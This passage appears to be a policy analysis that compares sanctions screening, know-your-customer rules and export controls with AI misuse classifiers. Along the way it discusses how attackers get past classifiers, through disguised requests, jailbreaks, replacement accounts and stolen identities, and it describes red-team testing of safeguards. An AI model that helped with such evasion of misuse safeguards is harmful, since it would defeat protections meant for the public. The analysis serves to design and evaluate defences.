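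OFAC did not publish the tool's scoring method, but the edit-distance formula shows how much such a formatting difference can lower a score. The two names score 40 if capital and small letters count as different characters. Converting both to lower case raises the score to 70, still below the usual thresholds. Removing the full stops as well raises it to 100, so these two ordinary cleaning steps would have caught the name without a change to the threshold.

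Apple also had other information that could have revealed the match. OFAC noted that the address in Apple's records was the same as the one on the sanctions list. Apple also had Stjepanovic's full name, but he appeared as an "account administrator" and Apple screened only people it had classed as "developers".

About two months after the listing, Apple helped to transfer some of SIS's apps to a company incorporated days after OFAC's announcement. SIS later transferred the rest to a third company, whose owner took over SIS's account and replaced the bank details. Apple did no further screening at either point. In February 2017, an improved version of Apple's tool flagged SIS, and Apple immediately stopped the payments linked to SIS's account, but it kept paying the company that had received the first batch of apps for several more months.

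The penalty calculation went as follows:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Statutory maximum | $74,331,860 |
| Apple's receipts from customers for SIS apps | $1,152,868 |
| Base penalty: half of the receipts | $576,434 |
| Settlement: 19 per cent below the base penalty | $466,912 |

The base penalty was low because Apple had reported the violations and OFAC judged the case non-egregious. OFAC made that judgment even though it found that the number and length of the violations, together with "multiple points of failure" in the programme, showed reckless disregard for sanctions requirements. If it had judged the case egregious, the base penalty would have been 64 times as high, at about $37.2 million (half the statutory maximum).

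OFAC also treated as aggravating factors the great benefit SIS got from Apple's payments, Apple's size and experience, and its slowness to stop all the payments after February 2017. In Apple's favour, the payments were small compared with its total business, it had received no penalty notice or finding of violation in the previous five years, and it answered OFAC's requests promptly. OFAC did not list having a screening programme as a mitigating factor. As part of the settlement, Apple confirmed that it had reconfigured the tool to handle capitals, spelling variations and national business suffixes, had begun reviewing the tool's logic annually, and now also screened the people and banks that receive developers' money.

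OFAC's penalty formula would work poorly for AI. In an ordinary, self-reported case, it ties the penalty to the value of the transaction, and a dangerous answer from a chatbot might account for only a few cents of a monthly subscription. A regulator that borrowed OFAC's approach would need another way to measure how serious a missed request was.

### TradeStation: two broken controls that nobody tested

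Apple's tool worked as configured, but the controls at the online brokerage TradeStation had stopped working, and the company didn't notice for almost a year.

TradeStation used two controls to keep out customers in sanctioned places. A firewall rejected connections from internet addresses in those places, and a separate tool checked each user's address at login. In April 2018 the company introduced new mobile software that caused the login tool to receive the address of TradeStation's own server in the United States instead of the user's, so every mobile customer appeared to be in the United States. The firewall kept blocking connections from sanctioned places until June 21, 2021, when an employee switched it off to install an update and forgot to switch it back on. Until June 2022, customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea could trade on their phones, and they made 481 trades worth $4,442,645.

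So the login tool had been useless on mobile for more than three years before the firewall failed. A company that looks only at the final outcome can't tell that one layer has broken as long as another still works. SecureBio ran into a similar problem with the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

TradeStation had two ways to find the fault. One was an automated tool that simulated logins from sanctioned places, but TradeStation's internet and cloud providers blocked the simulated logins before they reached its systems. The tool therefore couldn't show whether TradeStation's own controls worked, and it had never covered the mobile platform. The company stopped using it in November 2021 and did not replace it. The other was a daily report of blocked login attempts, which an outside service sent. An employee let the subscription lapse, and for over eight months the compliance staff did nothing about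 the missing reports.

OFAC (2026) set the base penalty at $2,221,322, half the value of the trades, because TradeStation had reported the violations and the case was not egregious. The company paid half of that, $1,110,661, though it had earned less than $2,000 from the trades. The payment was about 0.6 per cent of the statutory maximum, which would be at least $181.7 million for 481 violations at the current limit of $377,700 each. Apple had also paid about 0.6 per cent of its maximum.

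Beyond the two technical errors, OFAC found that TradeStation had failed to exercise "a minimal degree of caution or care" by leaving serious weaknesses in place for about a year. TradeStation had less excuse than most because OFAC had sent it a cautionary letter earlier in 2021 about other faults in its location blocking. OFAC also faulted the company for its lack of testing and its failure to react to the missing daily reports. It warned other firms against a "set it and forget it" approach and recommended checking that a control still works after any outage or upgrade.

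A working test of the mobile platform would probably have exposed the fault within days, which would have meant far fewer violations and removed OFAC's main complaint, though it would not have excused any trade that got through. In *OFAC Settlement Highlights Importance of Testing and Auditing Sanctions Compliance Controls*, Paul Hastings lawyers Lew and Hutchison (2026) draw on the case to advise companies to retest after every software change, even one that seems unrelated to compliance, and to keep a checklist of the alerts they expect to receive. They also accept that some human or technical error may be unavoidable.

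These lessons apply readily to misuse classifiers. A developer may change the model, the app around it or the classifier's settings many times a year, and any of these changes can break a safeguard that was working. The software error in Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty, which let text through after the classifier had flagged it, was this kind of fault. A regulator that took OFAC's approach would want to know how soon the developer's own tests had found the error.

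### New York's Part 504

OFAC looks at a company's controls mainly after something has gone wrong, but New York requires certain financial institutions to have sound controls from the start. The state's Department of Financial Services adopted this regulation, Part 504, in 2016. It covers banks chartered under New York law, state-licensed New York branches of foreign banks, and licensed check cashers and money transmitters. Each must run a "filtering program" that is "reasonably designed" to stop transactions that OFAC prohibits. Part 504 also requires a separate program to monitor completed transactions for signs of money laundering.

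The text, which the legal publisher Justia reproduces, lists what a filtering programme must include where applicable:

- technology or processes for matching names and accounts that suit the institution's own risks, customers and products;
- end-to-end testing before and after launch, including the matching logic, the quality of the data and the model itself;
- continuing analysis of whether the sanctions list and the threshold settings still fit the institution's risks;
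- documents that explain the intent and design of the tools.

The institution must also control and audit changes to the programme, fund it properly and employ qualified people. When it finds something that needs material improvement, it must record the problem and how it plans to fix it, and keep the record available to state inspectors.

The first draft of Part 504, from December 2015, was stricter than the final rule. It required matching technology "adequate to capture prohibited transactions", which the law firm WilmerHale (2016) read as apparently imposing strict liability. After industry comments, the department changed this to "reasonably designed to identify" such transactions. It also dropped a ban on changing a programme to reduce reports of suspicious activity because of the volume of alerts or a lack of resources. According to WilmerHale, the ban would have prevented institutions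 from adjusting their systems in response to large numbers of false positives. The final rule therefore leaves institutions some room to reduce false alarms. Developers of misuse classifiers would need similar room, because a rule that treated every loosening as a breach would make it hard to release updates like the one that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks.

By April 15 each year, the board of directors or one or more senior officers must certify that they have reviewed the relevant documents, that they have taken "all steps necessary" to confirm that the programme complies, and that, to the best of their knowledge, it does. If the board certifies, every director signs. The department introduced this requirement because it blamed weak programmes partly on a lack of accountability among senior managers.

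WilmerHale pointed out that the rule does not specify what signers should do if they know of a serious deficiency when the certificate falls due. AI developers would face this problem routinely, since testers keep finding new jailbreaks of the best-defended models. A signer could probably still certify honestly under the "reasonably designed" test, because a known weakness doesn't necessarily make the whole programme unreasonable. The signer would be in a much better position if the developer had recorded the weakness and was already fixing it.

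A bank that accurately certifies its compliance with Part 504 can still owe OFAC a penalty for a payment that its software missed, because Part 504 does not replace federal liability.

### The missing error rate

None of these rules limits how many names a system may miss or how many false alarms it may raise. OFAC does not even recommend a threshold. The terms of its search tool state that OFAC gives no advice on whether any particular confidence rating is appropriate, and that using the tool does not limit a user's liability. In separate guidance, OFAC (2021) tells users to run their own baseline checks because updates to the tool may change the results. OFAC's compliance framework calls for "appropriate" calibration, and Part 504 calls for thresholds that fit the institution's risks.

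OFAC has an obvious reason not to set a numerical accuracy standard. If it accepted a miss rate of, say, 5 per cent, companies would argue that misses within that limit should carry no penalty, an exemption that strict liability does not allow. The measured rate would also depend on the test set, as it did for GPT-5.6. In the FCA's exercise, the score was 15 points lower for slightly altered names than for exact ones.

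Even supervisors who have measured accuracy mostly describe it in words. The Finnish authority graded firms' results as good or poor but did not publish the score that separated the two. The FCA's earlier review, *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), criticised some firms for tools that were too sensitive, which overwhelmed staff with false alarms, and others for tools that missed minor variations in a name. It did not give a target score.

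The Emirati central bank came closest to a numerical standard. It said that it expected all firms to "meet global benchmarks", and it published the four percentages in the table above. This target would rise or fall with the performance of other institutions. The central bank gave no figure for false alarms, but it warned that too many can cause staff to overlook true matches. It expected firms to know how often their systems missed names and how often they raised false alarms. A firm could choose to catch more names and accept more false alarms, but it then had to show that it had enough people to review the alarms properly.

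## What do know-your-customer rules demand, and can identity checks make up for a classifier's errors?

Screening software can only check the name a customer has given. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to find out whether the name is real and, in many regimes, to watch what the customer does with the account. AI developers have begun to use identity similarly, lifting some safeguards for users they have vetted. This could help most when an honest professional and a criminal send the same request, which is where a misuse classifier is weakest.

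### Establishing who the customer is

Under the US customer identification rule in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a bank must generally obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account. A US person gives a taxpayer number, while anyone else can give either that or the number of a passport or certain other government documents. The bank may therefore never learn a foreign customer's nationality, which Anthropic was unable to check for its users in June 2026.

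The bank must then verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can inspect documents, such as a current passport or a company's certified articles of incorporation. It can also compare the customer's details with a credit bureau's records or a public database, or check references with other financial institutions. Its procedures must cover customers who never visit a branch or who lack current photo identification.

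The law requires these procedures to let the bank form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The bank has to verify identity only as far as is reasonable and practicable, given the risks of its accounts and customers. It would therefore probably not be in breach if a good forgery got past a sensible check. If the bank can't form a reasonable belief, its written procedures must set out when to refuse or close the account, what the customer may do in the meantime, and when to report the matter to the authorities.

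The FDIC (2024), a federal bank regulator, tells examiners in its manual that minor weaknesses and technical violations alone do not indicate an inadequate identification programme. But FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance* states that identifying customers does not by itself satisfy a bank's other duties, including those under OFAC's sanctions rules.

The rule also requires a bank to keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. The bank must keep its notes on which documents it saw, how else it checked the customer and how it resolved any substantive discrepancy for five years after making them. An examiner can use these records to judge whether the bank's belief about the customer's identity was reasonable at the time. An AI developer that lifts safeguards for "vetted" users would need similar records to show a court what the vetting involved.

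### Watching what the customer does

Banks must also carry out ongoing customer due diligence, which means understanding the nature and purpose of each customer relationship, using that to build a risk profile, and monitoring the account for suspicious transactions. They must keep customer information up to date, including, for a company, its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Knowing an account's purpose makes odd behaviour easier to spot, because a series of large foreign transfers would be more unusual for a corner shop than for an importer.

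Software does much of this monitoring. It applies rules or statistical models to transactions and raises an alert when a pattern crosses a threshold. An investigator then reviews the alert and decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN.

Transaction monitoring is probably a closer match to misuse monitoring than name screening is, because the software has to infer a purpose from behaviour and has no list of right answers. The main difference is that a bank can often let a payment go through and report it later, but a developer can't take back a dangerous answer. The bank rules are therefore a better model for the logs and account reviews behind a classifier than for the decision to block a request.

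A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but it can discuss the facts behind one, as five federal agencies confirmed in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction, or explain that it restricted an account because of suspected fraud. AI developers could do the same with a flagged security researcher, who might have a client's written permission to attack the system. If the classifier only refuses, the researcher has no chance to show that permission.

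### Most alerts lead nowhere

The best-known figures on false alarms come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group. The banks it surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, according to the American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation*. That is about four reports for every 100 alerts, but it doesn't mean that 4% of alerts led to a report, since several alerts can lead to one report and employees can report something the software missed.

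Among banks that kept track, the median share of reports that drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement was also 4 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives very roughly one inquiry for every 600 alerts. That ratio understates the reports' value, because investigators may use a report without contacting the bank. The number of reports has kept growing since then. Financial institutions filed more than 4.1 million in 2025, almost 8 per cent more than in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters.

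The surveyed banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on anti-money-laundering compliance, which includes much more than reviewing alerts. An AI developer could easily have as many flags to review as these banks had alerts. At the 0.05 per cent refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a service with 100 million requests a day would produce 50,000 flags a day, or about 18 million a year. People could hardly read all of them, so software would have to select which ones they see.

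Some banks already use a second risk score to decide which alerts staff investigate. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, describes one example in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). The bank trained a model to score each alert. Investigators review the high-risk alerts, while the system closes the low-risk ones and staff check a sample of them. The bank tracks the percentage of alerts that the system closed by mistake. A developer with a two-stage classifier could report the same kind of figure.

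Frequent false alarms do not make a bank's programme unlawful. The US rule requires internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and customer due diligence, but it sets no maximum share of false alarms. A bank gets into trouble when it responds to a large number of alerts by ignoring them.

### Testing just below the threshold

Investigators normally see only what the software has flagged, so a bank needs another way to find out what it missed. One common method is "below-the-line" testing:

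1. The bank takes a sample of cases that fell just short of triggering an alert.
2. Investigators review them as if they were real alerts.
3. If many of the cases turn out to be suspicious, the bank lowers the threshold.

"Above-the-line" testing works the other way. If cases just above the threshold are nearly all innocent, the bank may be able to raise it.

A developer could do the same with a classifier that blocks requests scoring above 0.5. Suppose 2,000 requests a day score between 0.4 and 0.5. Reviewers read a random sample of 200 and find six harmful ones, or 3 per cent, which suggests about 60 in the whole band. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch those 60 but also block about 1,940 harmless requests a day. The developer might decide against lowering it, and could use these estimates to justify that decision.

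The test is much less reliable when attackers try to fool the classifier, because a well-disguised request may score 0.05, far below the band the reviewers sampled. The developer would also need to sample much lower scores and keep paying people to attack the system.

The HKMA found no standard method for setting thresholds. Some banks set them a certain number of standard deviations above the average of past transactions, and others used percentiles. Banks also grouped customers with similar behaviour and set separate thresholds for each group, with stricter ones for high-risk customers. Poor grouping produced more false alarms and sometimes left higher risks unmonitored. Most banks reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also did so after a trigger such as a new product or a surge in alerts. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so triggered reviews would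 matter more than scheduled ones.

A bank that tests below the line also has to act on the results. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring software produced, largely because it had too few people to review more. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. It had been testing below the line since 2007, and in November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50 per cent of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The surveyed banks filed only about four reports per 100 ordinary alerts, so U.S. Bank was ignoring transactions far more likely to lead to a report than the alerts those banks usually reviewed.

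Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012. It kept the caps, and its chief compliance officer later removed references to them from a presentation for the chief executive. When the bank eventually reviewed a sample of the period, it found more than $318 million in suspicious activity that it had missed by suppressing alerts, and it filed 1,528 late reports. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for this and other violations.

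FinCEN called the violations wilful, which in a civil case of this kind requires only reckless disregard or wilful blindness. The bank's own tests were strong evidence of that. Not testing also carries legal risk, since FinCEN faulted the bank for failing to have its software independently validated. The employee who managed the system had written the validation himself. A developer that measures its classifier's misses will sometimes create embarrassing documents, so it also needs a record of how it responded.

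### The American reform in late 2026

FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would allow major action over how a bank runs its anti-money-laundering programme only if the failures are significant or systemic. According to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), this limit would not protect a bank that failed to establish a proper programme.

The line between running a programme badly and failing to establish one depends partly on whether a bank responds to new information. In FinCEN's example, a bank's tests show that a new type of customer is high-risk, but the bank keeps treating those customers as low-risk. Its programme would no longer count as "reasonably designed". A bank that doesn't update its programme after its risks change significantly could also face action for failing to establish one. FinCEN also warns against "paper programs" that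 look compliant but don't detect or prevent crime.

Applied to AI, this approach would usually treat a single harmful request that the classifier missed as an isolated failure in running the programme. But if the developer released a far more capable model and left the classifier unchanged, that could be a failure of design, even if nobody had yet misused the model.

The proposal was not yet final in late October. It would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues the final version, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to “Fundamentally Reform” BSA/AML Compliance*, so banks would not have to comply before late 2027. Regulators are still penalising serious failures. Morrison Foerster reports that in August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, FinCEN's largest penalty against a broker-dealer.

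On November 17, FinCEN proposed narrower changes to customer due diligence. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) explains that banks would no longer have to collect the same ownership information each time a company opened another account. They could also ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status where other risk factors justified it. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

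### How AI developers use identity

In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, identity checks mainly make bans effective. Their example of such a check is login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. The developer tests the identity check separately from its classifiers. One team attacks the model but keeps accounts that would have been banned, while a second team looks for ways around the identity check. The developer then adjusts the first team's results by adding the time a real attacker would spend replacing banned accounts.

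Trusted access goes further by giving vetted users fewer safeguards, as OpenAI does for security defenders with its Daybreak Blue setting. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic also works with outside partners, under the name Glasswing, on how to grade jailbreak severity.

Identity checks would help most with the high-risk dual-use work that Fable 5 blocks for everyone. Anthropic's list of this work includes penetration testing, exploit development, and security assessments of industrial control systems and payment networks. But Fable 5 also blocks some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection software, because Anthropic considers them too dangerous and attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. These techniques are in its prohibited category, so a user who proves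 they work for a reputable employer might still be refused.

A developer might vet a user by checking a passport, confirming that the user works for a security company, or reading the contract that authorises a particular test. Each check supports a different conclusion, and a passport alone doesn't show that the user has permission to attack a server. Under a rule like the one for banks, the developer would have to write down which checks it makes, which safeguards it lifts after each one, and how long it keeps the records. The same would apply to a programme for biologists, whose ordinary work a classifier can also flag as dangerous.

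### A worked example

Suppose a classifier stops 98 per cent of a persistent attacker's disguised requests, and the developer bans an account after five blocked requests. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting through, the attacker's chance of success on one account is:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent

An attacker who can open 20 accounts gets 100 attempts and has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. If an identity check limits the attacker to one account, the chance stays at 9.6 per cent, even though the classifier is no better.

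The check would probably slow an attacker more often than stop them. On these numbers, an attacker needs about ten accounts on average before one request gets through. The bans add less than an hour if replacing a banned account takes five minutes, but almost three weeks if getting another convincing identity takes two days. Clymer and colleagues express the risk in terms of time because many would-be attackers might give up before they succeed.

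The calculation overstates the safeguard's effectiveness in one respect, because attackers learn from each refusal and can pass a working jailbreak to someone with a clean account.

The ban rule would also remove innocent people if it counted every blocked request. In the first section's example, the classifier at the lower threshold blocked about 6 per cent of harmless requests. A legitimate user who sent 100 requests would be blocked about six times on average and lose the account. The developer would need a second check, or a human reviewer, before treating a blocked request as evidence for a ban.

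Verification can also change the base rate of harmful requests. The next table uses the same example classifier at its higher threshold, where it caught 80 per cent of harmful requests and blocked about 1 per cent of harmless ones. It assumes that harmful requests are a tenth as common among verified users.

| Per 10,000 requests | Unverified users, with blocking | Verified users, with blocking | Verified users, without blocking |
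|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful, let through | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless, blocked | 100 | 101 | 0 |
| Precision | 44% | 7% | not applicable |

Among verified users, 93 per cent of the blocked requests would be harmless. The real share could be higher, because security professionals send more requests that look like attacks. If the developer stopped blocking verified users' requests, ten harmful ones would get through, compared with twenty that would get past the classifier in the same number of requests from unverified users.

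This is the best case for trusted access, and it depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If more than 20 in 10,000 verified requests were harmful, turning off blocking for verified users would let through more harmful requests than the filtered public service does. Attackers have a strong reason to join a group with fewer safeguards, so the rate might rise once the programme became known. A count of requests also ignores severity. One criminal with an unfiltered model and a long project could do more damage than several people who each get a single answer past a classifier.

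Moving verified users to a separate service also helps the safeguards on the public one. If the users behind nine-tenths of the harmless requests moved, and no attackers did, the harmful share of the remaining requests would rise from 1 to about 9 per cent. The developer could then block a risky category on the public service while turning away far fewer honest users.

### What a verified identity leaves open

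*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists validating know-your-customer information among the "wicked problems" of preventing AI misuse, meaning open-ended problems that no single technical fix will solve. It classes training a model to refuse harmful requests as a "tame" problem. An attacker with a stolen identity can supply the right name, birth date and taxpayer number, so a developer that checks only whether the details match will approve the account. Photographs and live checks make this harder, but an attacker can also pay a real person to open an account and hand it over.

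Identity checks can also fail when the customer is a company. A front company can have genuine registration papers, and a final rule in August 2026 permanently exempted US companies from reporting their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Even when the company is honest, the developer may not know which employee is using the model. A disgruntled employee or someone with a stolen password would be trusted because the company is. Individual logins and monitoring of each user would help more than rechecking the company's incorporation papers.

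Resellers put another party between the developer and the user. The bank rule deals with a similar problem by letting a bank rely on another institution's identity checks if the reliance is reasonable and the other institution has a federal regulator and its own anti-money-laundering duties. The other institution must also certify each year, under contract, that it has carried out its anti-money-laundering programme. An AI developer could require the same contract and annual certificate from a reseller, but there would usually be no bank regulator to check that the certificate was true. The developer would have to audit the reseller or require users to verify their identities directly with the developer.

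Better checks also require more personal information. A record that links a passport to years of conversations would reveal far more than most bank statements, and below-the-line testing would have reviewers read messages that the classifier had labeled harmless. Information collected for one purpose may also be used for another. WilmerHale warns banks that Congress, state authorities or a future administration may examine why they collected immigration information and whether they gave any of it to immigration authorities. A developer that asked for nationality or employment details could face similar questions.

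Some legitimate users would fail the checks. An independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a student may have no established record. Banks are similarly tempted to drop whole categories of customers that cost too much to assess. FinCEN argues that this can push people towards financial services outside the regulated system, where crime is harder to detect, and it encourages banks to judge customers case by case. Researchers turned away by the major developers could likewise move to openly downloadable models, which they can run unmonitored. A trusted access programme therefore needs an appeal process and some way to qualify without an institution's backing.

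Finally, verifying someone's name doesn't establish what they intend to do. A licensed penetration tester can attack a company that never hired them. Banks deal with this by comparing an account's activity with its stated purpose. A developer could similarly ask the tester for a signed authorisation that names the systems to be tested, then flag requests aimed at anything else. The developer could then settle part of the question of intent by checking facts, much as it checks a name against a list. This would work best when the model itself connects to the target, because otherwise a tester can ask for exploit code for a client's mail server and later run it against someone else's.

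## Does export control law reach what a model tells its users?

Banking rules mostly restrict whom a company deals with, but export control law also restricts what it may tell people, which is closer to what a misuse classifier does. Some lawyers argue that an AI developer already exports controlled information whenever its model gives a foreigner certain technical answers. The argument has weaknesses, and the US government's past opinions on cloud software partly count against it.

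### The two US regimes

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles such as missiles and fighter jets.

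The EAR and the ITAR both control information as well as hardware. The EAR term is "technology". *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that this includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as proprietary information about how to produce Nipah virus. The ITAR term is "technical data", which means information required to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article.

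| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Commerce (BIS) | State (DDTC) |
| Main subject | Dual-use items | Defence articles |
| Controlled information | "Technology" | "Technical data" |
| Licence to share it with foreigners | Depends on the item, country and use, with various exceptions | Almost always, with narrow exemptions |
| Exclusion for public information | "Published" (broad) | "Public domain" (listed channels only) |

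According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover almost everything in the United States, but an exporter needs a licence only where another part of the regulations requires one.

A company can export information without sending anything abroad. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as either a transmission out of the United States or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology by letting a foreign person inspect an item that reveals it or through "oral or written exchanges". A release inside the United States is called a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to the foreign person's own country. An American who explains a controlled process to a Canadian in a Manhattan office has therefore exported it to Canada. US citizens, permanent residents and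 people with certain protected statuses don't count as foreign for this purpose, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

### Strict liability and "knowledge"

Civil liability for an unlicensed export is strict, according to *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Just Security article from the Law Reform Institute, a policy organisation. As with sanctions, careful filtering would therefore be no defence.

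Some export duties, though, apply only if a person "knows" certain facts. A US person may not provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a newer rule, in effect since November 2026. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China.

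Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning others.

It's unclear how a knowledge rule applies to a filter with a known error rate. In the first section's example, at the higher threshold, the classifier let through 9,820 requests, of which 20 were harmful. Each of those requests had about a 0.2 per cent chance of being harmful, which is not a high probability. But a developer that had measured its recall could be almost certain that some harmful requests got through that day. Knowledge rules usually concern a particular transaction or customer, so the developer would probably argue that knowing the total is not enough. Its case would be weaker if it logged flagged requests but still answered them, since 44 per cent of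 the flagged requests in the example were harmful.

BIS's "red flag" guidance lists signs that should make an exporter suspicious, such as a buyer who won't say what a product is for, whose business has no use for it, who offers cash for an expensive item that companies normally finance, or who turns down routine installation and training. Without a red flag, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says. Once it notices one, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. The guidance also warns exporters not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering awkward facts. If doubts remain, the exporter should hold off on the sale or contact BIS.

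A developer could treat blocked requests much the same way. If someone registered as a web designer keeps asking about toxin production, the mismatch is a red flag, and the developer should review the account, not just refuse each request. Turning off logging to avoid seeing such patterns would look a lot like self-blinding.

BIS also publishes guidelines for export compliance programmes, with eight elements: management commitment, risk assessment, export authorisation, recordkeeping, training, audits, handling violations, and building and maintaining the programme. Most resemble parts of OFAC's framework. Export authorisation means working out how the rules classify an item, who will receive it and whether it needs a licence. This would be the hardest element for an AI developer because a model may produce a new item with every answer, whereas a chipmaker can classify each product once.

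### The argument that an answer is an export

The definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it. Just Security gives the example of a schematic for a missile guidance system, which poses the same risk in a chat window as in a leaked document. A chatbot showing that schematic to a foreign user looks much like a release. Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects* warns that a model can repeat or combine controlled information from its training data.

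The exporter is harder to identify. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to "determine and control" the sending of items abroad. When Boeing ships aircraft parts to a foreign buyer, Boeing is clearly the exporter. Just Security argues that when a user in China gets a controlled answer from an American chatbot, the user is the recipient, so the exporter must be the company that built the model and gave the user access. That company can add safeguards, screen its users or restrict access, so it has some control over what leaves the country. Because liability is strict, a jailbreak would not automatically absolve the company. The argument covers only closed models that one company both develops and runs.

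The point about control is probably the weakest part of this argument, because Boeing knows what is in the crate, whereas a developer usually doesn't know what its model will tell a particular user. Under BIS's definition of release, any act that causes a release "to yourself or another person" needs authorisation whenever an export would, so a foreign user who jailbreaks a model to get controlled source code could also be breaking the rule. The user's liability wouldn't clear the developer, and a US agency would usually find it much easier to penalise an American company than an anonymous user overseas.

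Bloomfield and colleagues are more cautious. They write that if a public model gave controlled biological information to foreign citizens, this "could be" a deemed export for which the developer or deployer is responsible. Two of the three work at the Law Reform Institute, so their article is not independent support for the institute's view.

The institute also tested whether models produce such information. It worked with an expert who had analysed for DDTC whether ITAR covered particular items. Without using jailbreaks, they asked publicly available models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of defence articles. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

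The test proves only that a model can give answers that are likely controlled. Just Security gives no rate, so such answers might have come up once in five questions or once in five hundred. Nobody built the items to see whether the answers were accurate. The institute kept the categories secret to avoid giving people a guide to evading ITAR, which is sensible but prevents others from repeating the test. "Likely" controlled is also an expert assessment, not a ruling by DDTC. But the test used plain questions, which probably understate what a determined user could extract. Models have also become much more capable since then, although their safeguards have improved too.

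### Information that is already public

Much of what a chatbot tells people is already on the internet, and both the EAR and ITAR exclude public information. Under the EAR, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, for example in an open library or on a public website. ITAR excludes information only if it is public through specific channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. Information on a public web page might therefore fall outside the EAR but still be covered by ITAR.

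These exclusions don't cover everything a model writes. Just Security points out that a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published. It also argues that an answer written for one user is not "published" merely because the chatbot is open to everyone. This argument matters only if the answer contains something new, because information repeated from a public web page is already published.

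Suppose ten public papers each describe one step of an industrial process. A model puts the steps in order and works out an operating temperature that appears in none of the papers. The temperature is new information, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the ordering is also new. A classifier that scores how dangerous the finished answer is would not resolve that disagreement.

The EAR also control some public information. They cover files for producing certain firearms, even after someone has posted them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

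The Bureau of Industry and Security can remove or change an export control when foreign suppliers offer something comparable, but it decides case by case. The boundary Anthropic set for Fable 5's classifiers, by contrast, loosens automatically as competitors improve.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

The main argument for developers is BIS's past position on cloud software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that letting foreigners use software remotely is generally not an export. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

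The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, under these opinions, no export occurs as long as the foreign user can't download the software and doesn't otherwise receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. A foreign engineer who uses a spreadsheet on an American server gets back calculations based on their own figures, but if the same engineer asks a model for an advanced radar design, the answer may itself be controlled technology. The opinions therefore help a developer argue that access to a model is not an export, but offer little protection if the model's answer is controlled.

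Advisory opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may carry limited weight on the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS says in its regulations that nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is "subject to the EAR". According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated access to a model through an API, the interface that other software uses to call it, as a controlled release.

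The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The official summary on Congress Docket's page for the bill describes remote access as a foreign person's access over a network to an item under US jurisdiction. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's page on the bill, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. The bill was still pending in late June.

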